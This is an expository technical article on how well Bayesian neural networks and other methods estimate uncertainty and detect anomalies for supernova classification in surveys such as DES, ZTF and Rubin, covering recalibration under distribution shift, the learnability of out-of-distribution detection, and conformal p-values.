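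Both studies therefore compared the average entropy of the predictions for artificial curves with the average for simulated supernovae. A positive difference means the network was less certain about the artificial curves, as it should be. The table shows the differences for the two-class task, but only the sign of the difference for dropout in the 2019 study.

| Artificial curves | Dropout, 2019 | Ordinary network, 2022 | Dropout, 2022 | Bayes by Backprop, 2022 |
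|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | positive | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled | negative | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Random | positive | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Sine wave | negative | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With dropout, the results for shuffled and random curves swapped between the two studies. In the 2019 study, Bayes by Backprop also had a positive difference for reversed and random curves, larger than dropout's. When the networks classified supernovae into three or seven types, entropy also fell for some of the artificial curves.

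Möller and de Boissière looked for the cause with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They first trained Bayesian networks without recurrence, which process the whole image at once. Given random pixels, these networks assigned a low probability to every digit, so the entropy was high. They also trained recurrent networks, which process the image row by row. Given random pixels, the dropout version assigned a high probability to one digit. Möller and de Boissière call this a collapse onto a single class, and it gives strange inputs a very low entropy. The paper is inconsistent about the Bayes by Backprop version, describing large variance over several digits in the text but a collapse in a figure caption.

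They conclude that the same collapse probably explains the negative values for supernovae. They add that supernova brightness varies by several orders of magnitude, which leaves artefacts in the input even after rescaling and may make the problem worse. The networks' behaviour on the digits improved only after extensive tuning. Someone tuning a deployed classifier would also need examples of the strange inputs in advance.

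The 2022 paper suggests instead that the random curves may resemble noisy supernovae. This explanation is not convincing by itself, because noisy supernovae are hard to classify, so resembling them should raise the entropy. The ordinary network had the same difference of −0.02, so sampling the weights did not change the result for these curves.

Even the positive values are weak evidence that the networks can flag anomalies. The largest difference in the table is 0.10, presumably in nats, out of a possible 0.693. Averages also do not show how much the two groups overlap. Neither paper reports an AUROC or a false-positive rate, so the results do not show how many anomalies an astronomer could catch for a given number of false alarms.

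The uncertainty helped to find misclassified supernovae. In 2019, raising the cutoff on the dropout probability from 0.5 to 0.9 removed about three-quarters of the core-collapse supernovae that the network had mistaken for type Ia, and lost fewer than 5% of the real type Ia supernovae. Rejecting every object with a standard deviation above 0.05 worked about equally well. So the standard deviation was a good indicator of misclassification on this task, but it has not been shown to add information beyond the probability.

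### From simulations to a real telescope

In the 2022 study, Möller and de Boissière also tested their approach on real data. They applied networks trained on simulated DES curves to candidates from the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey in California with an alert stream about a tenth the size of Rubin's. The candidates came from Fink, one of Rubin's seven brokers.

On simulated type Ia supernovae, the median probability averaged 0.9 for both Bayesian methods, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for dropout and 0.001 for Bayes by Backprop. On the ZTF candidates, the average probability was 0.6, and the standard deviations were 0.19 for dropout and 0.27 for Bayes by Backprop. The networks were much less certain about data from a different telescope, as Bayesian networks should be, and a change this large would be easy to notice without labels.

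Without confirmed labels, though, the test cannot show whether 0.6 was the right level of confidence. That average would be correct if 60% of the candidates were type Ia, but far too low if 95% were. Fink had picked the candidates with classifiers such as SuperNNova itself, trained on ZTF-like data, so a similar program had already classified them as likely type Ia supernovae. The sample therefore gives little evidence of how the networks would handle truly unfamiliar objects.

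The change of telescope may not be the only cause either. Möller and de Boissière describe the ZTF objects as early candidates, whereas the simulated light curves were complete. An incomplete light curve is harder to classify, whichever telescope recorded it. Cutting off the simulated curves at the same stage would have made the comparison fairer.

Interpreting the uncertainty for a single real object is harder still. *Bayesian Neural Networks and supernova classification* (Möller, 2025) shows a DES candidate for which dropout and Bayes by Backprop gave different uncertainties. The uncertainty was large between days 20 and 30, when the measurements were noisy. It was large again between days 50 and 60, but noise explains this less well, and a second peak in the light curve may be responsible.

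### The cost of 50 samples

In 2019, SuperNNova's ordinary network classified 23,280 light curves a second on a graphics processor, while its Bayesian versions classified 342 (dropout) and 264 (Bayes by Backprop). On a normal desktop processor, the figures were 2,820, 58 and 56. At the desktop speeds, seven million alerts would take the ordinary network about 41 minutes and either Bayesian version around 34 hours.

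Drawing fewer samples saves most of that time. In 2022, Möller and de Boissière timed the classification of 1,000 light curves:

| Network | Samples | Accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 98.29% | 10 |
| Dropout | 50 | 98.39% | 342 |
| Dropout | 20 | 98.39% | 142 |
| Dropout | 5 | 98.39% | 39 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 50 | 98.09% | 315 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 20 | 97.89% | 129 |
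| Bayes by Backprop | 5 | 97.89% | 35 |

With five samples, the accuracy hardly changes and the Bayesian versions take only about four times as long as the ordinary network. But accuracy is the wrong measure of what is lost by taking fewer samples, because the purpose of sampling is to estimate the uncertainty. If the sampled probabilities are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from five of them is typically off by about 35%, compared with 10% for 50. Möller and de Boissière left the effect of fewer samples on the uncertainties for future work.

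### What the Dark Energy Survey and Fink have used since

DES has used SuperNNova for its main results, but with ordinary networks. Möller, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Energy Survey 5-year photometrically identified Type Ia Supernovae*, started with 31,636 candidates and removed most of the out-of-distribution objects with simple rules before applying any network. For example, they dropped objects that the survey detected in several years, since a supernova fades within months. The rules left 14,070 candidates, including 37 of the 55 known active galactic nuclei (galaxies whose central black hole makes them flicker). Requirements on distance and data quality then reduced the sample to 2,381, including three of the known nuclei.

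An ensemble of networks classified 1,863 of the 2,381 as type Ia, and 1,484 of those were good enough for cosmology. Möller and colleagues also ran the two Bayesian versions to test whether their uncertainties could reveal out-of-distribution objects.

*The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2024) describes itself as the first supernova cosmology analysis to use machine-learning classification. It uses SuperNNova's recurrent network to estimate the probability that each supernova is type Ia, then weights the supernova by that probability. A calibration error would therefore directly affect the measured expansion of the universe. A reanalysis with the same title (2025) kept the recurrent network and compared it with two classifiers of different design, SCONE and SNIRF, to estimate uncertainty about the model and the systematic error from classification.

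The broker Fink used SuperNNova to classify ZTF alerts for years before Rubin's stream began. *Early Science with Rubin* (Möller, 2026) describes how Fink searched 11 million early Rubin alerts for type Ia supernovae. Cuts on data quality, known stars, quasars and flat light curves left 0.5% of the stream. Fink then kept objects for which an ensemble of SuperNNova networks gave an average probability above 0.5. These made up 0.01% of the stream, or about 1,100 alerts. The slides mention no Bayesian network and no cutoff on the spread of the ensemble. Fink searches for anomalies with a separate pipeline.

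The Bayesian versions are more likely missing because researchers are still testing them than because of speed alone. If the same cuts left 0.5% of seven million alerts, the classifier would have 35,000 to process, which would take about ten minutes even at 2019 desktop speeds. Möller's slides include a page from a manuscript that compares an ordinary network, an ensemble and Bayesian networks on 1,197,096 simulated Rubin light curves. One of the methods is SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) also lists fully Bayesian classification as something still to develop for Rubin.

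The simulations are a more immediate problem for every version. *Forecast for growth-rate measurement using peculiar velocities from LSST supernovae* (2025) reports that SuperNNova found 92.3% of the type Ia supernovae in simulated Rubin data, with 1.15% contamination from other types. But Möller notes that simulated Rubin data differ from the first real alerts. Until enough of Fink's candidates have spectra, nobody can check whether the ensemble's probabilities are calibrated on the real stream.

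## Why can uncertainty be wrong on data unlike the training set?

Training data constrain a network's predictions for inputs like the training examples. For other inputs, a Bayesian network's predictions depend largely on its prior. Those predictions may be confident, as SuperNNova's were for some random curves, or close to noise. Calibration measured before a shift can also fail after it, and restoring it without new labels requires an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm.

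### Uncertainty far from the data depends on the prior

A prior over weights is also a prior over functions, because each set of weights defines one function from inputs to outputs. For an input far from the training data, the uncertainty stays high only if the functions that fit that data give different outputs there.

The functions that remain plausible after training may agree even on inputs far from the training data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere, and g generated the data. The observations soon rule out h. The model is then certain about every input, however far it lies from the data, even though the inference was exact.

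Gaussian processes show how the prior produces this effect, because their uncertainty has an exact formula. A Gaussian process is defined by its kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training on examples x_1 to x_n, the variance of the function at a new input x* is

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ_i β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i)

where the coefficients β_i depend on the data and on x*. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is the reduction due to the training examples.

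Correct Bayesian inference can give high or zero variance far from the training data, depending on the kernel. The popular RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), depends only on the distance between two inputs. With a single noise-free training example, the variance is 0 at that example, 0.63 at a distance of l and more than 0.999 at a distance of 3l. The variance works as an anomaly score because it returns to its prior value of 1 away from the data. The kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ allows only straight lines through the origin, so one noise-free example away from the origin fixes the slope and makes the variance zero everywhere.

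With a suitable prior, a network with infinitely wide layers is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the layers' nonlinear function. D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact uncertainty for several designs on two-dimensional data from two clusters. With the widely used ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, the prior variance varied across inputs and the kernel did not behave like a distance. The uncertainty therefore followed the data less closely than with the RBF kernel. Finite-width networks behaved similarly when their weights were sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow.

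An infinitely wide ReLU network trained to distinguish two handwritten digits was much less certain about one genuine digit than about one picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning picked these two images as extreme cases, so the comparison does not show how often such reversals occur.

Engineers can build networks whose kernels resemble the RBF kernel, for example by using a cosine activation function. But the link between the RBF kernel's variance and the density of the data probably weakens badly as the number of input dimensions grows, and a prior that suits anomaly detection may give less accurate predictions. On periodic data, a kernel restricted to periodic functions had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although the two ranges of error overlapped. The periodic kernel's uncertainty did not rise outside the training range. This is appropriate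 if the pattern continues there, but engineers cannot tell from the training data whether it does.

### Input directions that were constant in training

A Bayesian network can also fail by keeping uncertainty that ordinary training would remove. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared a Bayesian network, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to an ordinarily trained one. The Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

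They explain the reversal with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight that multiplies it has no effect on any training prediction. The weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior, but in ordinary training the penalty on large weights pushes the weight towards zero.

If noise later brightens the corners of the images, the Bayesian network multiplies those pixels by random weights, while the ordinary network is unaffected. For example, if 100 corner pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior standard deviation of the weights is 1, each first-layer neuron in the Bayesian network receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 5.

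The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training:

Σ_j c_j x_j = c_0

When the training inputs always satisfy a linear relation, the matching combination of weights and bias in the first layer keeps its prior distribution. This happens, for example, when two columns vary but always add up to 1. Izmailov and colleagues extend the proof to convolutional networks, where the relation has to hold within small patches of the image. They also added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, which harmed the Bayesian network's performance but hardly affected the ordinary network's. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. In a deployed classifier, a column that was always zero in training could cause the same problem if a software update began to fill it.

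Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because each member is an ordinarily trained network with near-zero weights in the unused directions. Monte Carlo dropout is also close to ordinary training. Both methods approximate the posterior less accurately than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does, so a more accurate posterior does not guarantee better predictions after a shift.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is a small constant. Weights then have almost no prior variance in directions where the training inputs never vary. With this prior, Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles in several tests, but they still did worse than ordinary training on images with altered contrast. These results come from small networks, because even those took hours on eight processors. The main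 comparisons report accuracy, so they do not show whether the stated probabilities were calibrated.

### Why a fitted temperature can fail

Engineers often repair calibration after training by temperature scaling, which divides every score by one positive number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

They choose the temperature T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels in a validation set, which is labelled data kept apart from training. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. The order of the classes does not change, so the accuracy stays the same.

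Suppose the score for "supernova" is four points higher than the score for "other" in a group of alerts, and 88% of those alerts are supernovae. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the classifier's probability from 0.98 to the correct 0.88. Now the images become noisier, and only 73% of alerts with the same four-point lead are supernovae. The correct temperature would be 4, but the classifier still uses 2 and gives 0.88. The distribution of scores may not have changed, in which case only labels could reveal the error.

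Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a change in class frequencies, because two classes with equal scores each get a probability of 0.5 at every temperature. Correcting for the change requires adding a constant to one of the scores.

More flexible corrections need more labels because they have more parameters to estimate. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that calibration functions degrade when data are scarce and can harm a classifier that was already well calibrated.

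*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles on test images corrupted at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption increased. Good calibration on clean images did not reliably carry over to corrupted ones. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on clean images but fell clearly behind ensembles under corruption. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks seemed to be enough for most of the benefit.

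In more recent tests, too, a model's confidence was a poor safeguard on unfamiliar data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested classifiers that label brain recordings and can decline to answer. On familiar recordings, a confidence rule that rejected predictions with a low top probability kept 88.1% of all predictions, with an accuracy of 83.8%. An OOD detector kept 98.5%, with an accuracy of 80.8%. When unfamiliar recordings were mixed in, the confidence rule kept 89.2% of the inputs, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. The detector kept 49.5%, and its accuracy hardly changed, at 80.7%. Using both gave the best accuracy in both settings.

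The recordings test measured the accuracy of the accepted predictions, not their calibration, so it doesn't change the 2019 ranking of calibration methods. It is still a reason to check for unfamiliar inputs separately instead of relying on one confidence score.

### Recalibrating without new labels

Old labels can still help to recalibrate a classifier if some relation between inputs and labels has survived the shift. Under covariate shift, the surviving relation is P(y | x). Each old labelled example then receives the weight

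w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and engineers refit the temperature on the weighted examples. They can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability s of being new, the weight is s / (1 − s).

Suppose a classifier gave each of 1,000 old alerts a 0.9 probability of being a supernova. Supernovae make up 92% of the 900 bright alerts and 70% of the 100 faint ones, or 89.8% overall, so the classifier looks well calibrated. In the new stream, 30% of such alerts are bright and 70% are faint. Reweighting the old alerts to match this mix gives each bright alert a weight of 1/3 and each faint one a weight of 7, which lowers the estimated frequency of supernovae to 76.6%. This correction is only as reliable as the 100 faint labels, which carry 70% of the total weight. By the usual formula for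 effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted labels carry about as much information as 200 unweighted ones.

The weights also require the labelled set to cover the range of the new data. If the new stream contains objects fainter than any in the labelled set, no labelled example can represent them. Spectroscopic labels often leave this gap because they come mostly from bright objects. Pure covariate shift would not harm calibration if the classifier gave the exact P(y | x) for every input. Reweighting is needed because the classifier's errors cancelled in the old mixture of inputs but do not cancel in the new one.

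Under label shift, the surviving relation is P(x | y), so the classifier has the same hit rate and the same rate of false identifications as before. Suppose that, on old labelled data, it called 90% of supernovae and 5% of other objects "supernova". It now gives that answer for 22% of a new stream. If π is the new share of supernovae, then

0.22 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

and π = 0.20. Engineers can now correct each probability by multiplying it by the new frequency of its class, dividing by the old one, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. If supernovae were half of the old data, a stated probability of 0.7 becomes 0.37.

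This calculation fails if the classes themselves look different. If a camera fault makes the classifier call 15% of other objects "supernova" instead of 5%, an output of 22% corresponds to a true share of only 9%, less than half the estimate. A new class of object could also inflate the count. Finally, π can't be determined unless the hit rate and the rate of false identifications differ clearly.

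The share of "supernova" answers could rise because of a real increase in supernovae or because of the camera fault, and the share alone doesn't show which. Comparing the inputs more fully might, but it cannot rule out concept shift. Someone therefore has to justify the assumption from what they know about the system, such as whether the telescope has moved to a different field or its camera has changed.

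### Do OOD methods answer the right question?

Recalibration also assumes that the new inputs belong to the known classes. The system needs to flag inputs that don't, and many methods do this using the classifier's uncertainty or its internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach is misconceived, because neither one measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. High uncertainty means that the classifier cannot choose between the known labels, and a large distance in feature space means that the input produces unusual features.

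Both errors occur in their tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of its photographs show several known objects, so the models were uncertain about them even though they are in-distribution. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from ones of unknown classes was only about 0.6. The models gave confident answers for other unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, methods based on the output scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models.

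Scores based on distances between features can also fail, because a network may not learn features that separate new classes from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. A standard distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

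To see how much of the failure was unavoidable, they also trained a linear classifier on features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images. Real detectors lack this advantage because their developers do not know the anomalies beforehand. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 on difficult images. Practical methods did worse, largely because they did not isolate the useful features, which varied with the kind of anomaly.

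Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty does not remove the problem, because it falls as ordinary training data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. When they tested a last-layer Laplace approximation, more training data made it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until its performance was close to that of a network without a distribution over its weights.

A model of the inputs themselves, p(x), leaves out what the anomalies look like, although it seems like a more direct solution. Suppose ordinary inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs of −1 and 1 have the same density under the ordinary distribution, but the ratio that matters, p(x | OOD) / p(x), is about 55 times as high at 1 as at −1.

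This example also shows the limit of the criticism, because computing the ratio requires knowledge of the anomalies, which the operator usually lacks. Li and colleagues are right that common scores do not estimate the probability that an input is OOD, but no method can estimate it from ordinary data without assuming something about what else may arrive.

### When is OOD detection learnable?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) made this limit precise. Their learner receives labelled in-distribution examples but no OOD ones. They call detection learnable if, as examples accumulate, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve. This must hold for every combination of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration.

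If ordinary and OOD inputs can overlap without restriction, no learner can approach the best detection rule in every case. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 0.8 and 1.8. In the overlap between 0.8 and 1, the best rule accepts inputs if 10% of the stream is OOD and flags them if 90% is. The training data are identical in both cases, so a learner cannot tell from them which rule to use.

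Detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the work, proves results for both the error rate and AUROC. Even without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Otherwise, any training sample leaves gaps that could contain either kind of input.

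The positive results hold only under certain conditions. If inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible ordinary distributions, OOD detection is learnable, as measured by the error rate, exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each ordinary distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest achievable error both on ordinary inputs and on every permitted kind of OOD input. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

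In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that the usual definition of learnability is stricter than it needs to be, because it requires one sample size that suffices for every distribution. Letting the necessary number of examples depend on the distribution turns several negative results into positive ones. For example, if a gap of more than τ always separates ordinary from OOD inputs, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the ordinary region. But without such a gap or some other structure, even this weaker kind of learning can be impossible, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

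The guarantee may still need far more data than anyone has. Dividing each of 20 features into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ cells, and a detector that relies on nearby examples could need one in each cell that ordinary inputs occupy. Real data usually fill far fewer cells, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such structure may explain why detectors work in practice. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) concludes from each paper that learnability requires a known relation between ordinary and OOD inputs, or limits on the rules the learner may choose.

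### The case for ensembles and known outliers

The infinite-data argument is weaker against ensembles in ordinary use. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the Bayesian layer lost its advantage over the ordinary network as data accumulated, but it was not shown to perform worse. A system with few labels is also far from having infinite data. The results of Ovadia and colleagues and of Izmailov and colleagues support using ensembles to keep predictions accurate and calibrated when familiar classes look different, but they do not show that disagreement within an ensemble will reveal a new class.

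Combining signals may help with new classes. *CORE* (2026) adds the classifier's confidence to a score based on the part of the features that the confidence does not use. This method had the highest average AUROC, 0.849, across five combinations of model and dataset, and ranked first in three, but an AUROC of that size still leaves many errors. Li and colleagues found that earlier combined scores did not consistently beat simple ones, so the gain may depend on how the signals are combined.

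Faulty benchmarks account for some of the disagreement. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted a class from the training data as OOD. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. Benchmarks can also overstate a method's performance. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites an analysis of VOS, a method that trains object detectors with synthetic outliers. The analysis found that VOS's advantage largely disappeared when ordinary and unfamiliar objects came from the same image collection, so much of its success may have come from differences between collections.

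Training on real outliers gives the model some of the information that Li and colleagues say it lacks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021), a supervised detector trained using arbitrary other images as outliers was more reliable than an unsupervised one. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class when it is given an outlier. Li and colleagues confirm that it improved detection on most of their benchmarks with new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, because the network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images.

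An extra "other" class works under similar conditions. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans into "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Known outliers are therefore most useful against faults that recur. Rubin's reliability model learned from thousands of labelled artefacts, so it can be expected to reject similar ones, but there is no assurance that it will reject a new kind of fault.

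## How does an anomaly score become a flag with a known false-alarm rate?

To flag inputs at a known false-positive rate, an operator compares each new anomaly score with the scores of inputs known to be ordinary. This works for any score, however well it detects anomalies. But when anomalies are rare, even a 1% rate produces far more false flags than true ones, and guaranteeing a much lower rate requires a very large number of ordinary examples.

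### Scores that need no distribution over weights

The simplest anomaly score for a classifier is 1 minus its highest softmax probability. But the softmax uses only the differences between class scores. An alert that scores 2 for "supernova" and 0 for "other" gets a probability of 0.88, and so does one that scores 12 and 10. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The two alerts have energies of −2.13 and −12.13. Training tends to raise the class scores of familiar inputs, which lowers their energy, so the first alert, with the higher energy, counts as more unusual.

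Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, compares the input's features φ with the average features μ_k of each class and takes the smallest result:

min_k (φ − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_k)

Here Σ is the covariance of the features within a class, so a deviation adds less to the score in a feature that normally varies a lot. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 4.

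An isolation forest needs neither classes nor a neural network. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the data at a random value until every example is alone. Unusual examples tend to be isolated after few splits, so an example's score is higher when its average number of splits across the trees is lower. If 1,000 alerts have a brightness between 0 and 1 and one more has a brightness of 10, the first split on brightness isolates the brightest alert about 90% of the time.

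An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. One trained on ordinary inputs should rebuild unusual ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. For data that arrive over time, a model can instead predict the next observation, and the score is the size of its prediction error.

### Predicting the next measurement

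In *Real-Time Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Transient Surveys*, Muthukrishna, Mandel and colleagues (2021) built two detectors that predict an object's brightness three days ahead. They simulated about 10,000 light curves for each of 11 classes, as the ZTF survey would record them, and built a separate model for each of five classes. An object that fits none of the models of common supernovae is a candidate anomaly.

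The first detector is a neural network that reads up to 48 days of past measurements and outputs a predicted brightness with an uncertainty. It uses Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes. The second fits a formula with a handful of parameters, the Bazin function, to the measurements so far:

f(t) = A exp(−(t − t₀)/τ_fall) / (1 + exp(−(t − t₀)/τ_rise)) + B

A sets the height of the curve, B sets the background, t₀ sets the time of the peak, and the two τ values set how fast the object brightens and fades. The prior for these parameters comes from fits to many light curves of the same class, so it gives higher probability to brightening and fading speeds typical of that class.

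Both detectors use the same score. At each step, they compute

χ² = (predicted − observed)² / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

and average it over the filters. The anomaly score is the square root of the average χ² over all clear measurements so far. If a model predicts 100 ± 3 and the telescope measures 120 ± 4, then χ² is 400/25 = 16, which on its own would give a score of 4. Familiar objects should score about 1. The network overestimated its own uncertainty, so Muthukrishna and colleagues multiplied it by 0.2 before computing the score.

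The simple formula detected anomalies much better than the network. *Real-time Detection of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series of Astronomical Data* (Muthukrishna, Mandel and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper on the same work, reports that the formula's AUROC was well above 0.8 for most rare classes, while the network's averaged 0.66. The network was better at predicting the class it had learned, but it also predicted other classes well, so its errors did not set them apart. An autoencoder that is too flexible can fail in the same way, by rebuilding anomalies as accurately as ordinary inputs.

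The team also tested the formula on real ZTF objects, with 3,146 type Ia supernovae as the ordinary class and 251 objects of four other kinds as anomalies. A threshold of about 4.5 gave the highest precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Precision was above 80% for two of the four kinds and above 65% for the others. Catching more than 90% of the anomalies required a threshold of about 2 or lower, which lowered precision. Two of the kinds had fewer than 30 objects each, so their figures are rough.

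### Compressing the light curve

Villar, Cranmer and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Active Anomaly Detection of Extragalactic Transients*, used an autoencoder to compress each light curve to ten numbers. They then looked for unusual values among those numbers rather than using the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Their data were 1,129,184 events from a simulation of three years of Rubin observations.

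A Gaussian process first fills in the brightness in each filter at every observation time. A recurrent autoencoder, trained without labels on about 1% of the events, then compresses the curve into ten numbers. An isolation forest of 1,000 trees scores these numbers, and the system converts the score to a percentile. Villar and colleagues estimated the score's uncertainty by scoring ten copies of each curve, with the brightness and estimated distance varied within their errors.

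Common supernovae (types Ia, II and Ibc) made up 86% of the events. Villar and colleagues kept only events with high and stable scores, and about 95% of the resulting sample belonged to rarer types. But one such selection, from the top 5% of scores, kept only about 5% of the superluminous supernovae, a rare and very bright type, along with 0.03% of types Ia and II. The system did more than pick out bright objects, because half of the brightest 1% of events were type Ia supernovae and only about 4% were superluminous.

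Some high scores came from bad data. Every type Ia supernova that passed the strictest percentile cut had a badly wrong distance estimate, which would make a nearby supernova seem enormously bright. The purity figure also excludes active galactic nuclei, which Villar and colleagues analysed separately. They expect the real stream to contain far more of these nuclei than the simulation did, probably millions.

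About 65% of the rare objects that the system flagged crossed the threshold before their peak, early enough to take a spectrum.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means for rare anomalies

Precision depends on both the detector and how common anomalies are. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 alerts are true anomalies, and a detector catches 90% of them with an FPR of 1%. It flags 90 anomalies and 9,999 normal alerts (1% of the other 999,900), so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The table shows how precision would change at lower FPRs if the detector still caught 90% of anomalies, although in practice a stricter threshold would also miss more of them.

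| FPR | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Published precision figures can be misleading when anomalies are much more common in the test set than in deployment. In one of the simulated tests by Muthukrishna and colleagues, about 70% of objects with a score between 3 and 5 at first detection were true anomalies. More than 25 days later, about 90% of those with a score above 3 were. But the paper notes that anomalies made up around half of that test set. A precision of 90% on such a set means the detector was nine times as likely to flag an anomaly as an ordinary object. With one anomaly per 10,000 alerts, the same detector would be right about once in 1,100 flags.

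### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value converts any anomaly score into a number with a known false-alarm rate. The operator first sets aside n ordinary examples that played no part in building the detector. These are the calibration set, and the detector gives them scores s_1 to s_n. A new input with score s then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as a new input's score, the input's p-value is p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Flagging every input with p ≤ α gives a false-positive rate of at most α.

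The proof assumes only that an ordinary new input is exchangeable with the n calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely.

1. Suppose there are no ties. The new score is then equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest, so its rank r is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1.
2. By definition, p = r / (n + 1).
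3. So p ≤ t exactly when r ≤ t(n + 1). The number of such ranks is t(n + 1) rounded down, and each has probability 1/(n + 1). The probability that p ≤ t is therefore at most t.
4. A tie counts against the new input, so it can only raise p and make a false flag less likely.

The proof holds even if the score is bad at detecting anomalies. A detector that gave random scores would have valid p-values, but with a threshold of 0.01 it would flag only 1% of anomalies, the same rate as for ordinary inputs. The method also works for a detector already in use, because the operator only has to score a new set of ordinary examples. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents *nonconform*, a Python package that supports this use.

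A p-value of 0.005 means that an ordinary input would get a p-value this low at most 0.5% of the time, not that the input has a 0.5% chance of being ordinary. In the stream of a million alerts, more than 99% of those flagged at a threshold of 0.01 would be ordinary. The guarantee fails if new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, for example because the stream has drifted since the operator collected that set.

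The false-alarm rate applies to one test of one alert, but an object that stays visible produces many alerts. In a sample of about 1,000 simulated supernovae, Villar and colleagues found that about 7% rose above the 99th-percentile threshold at some point, although by definition only 1% were above it at their last observation. An operator who flags an object the first time it crosses the threshold will therefore get more false alarms per object than the nominal rate.

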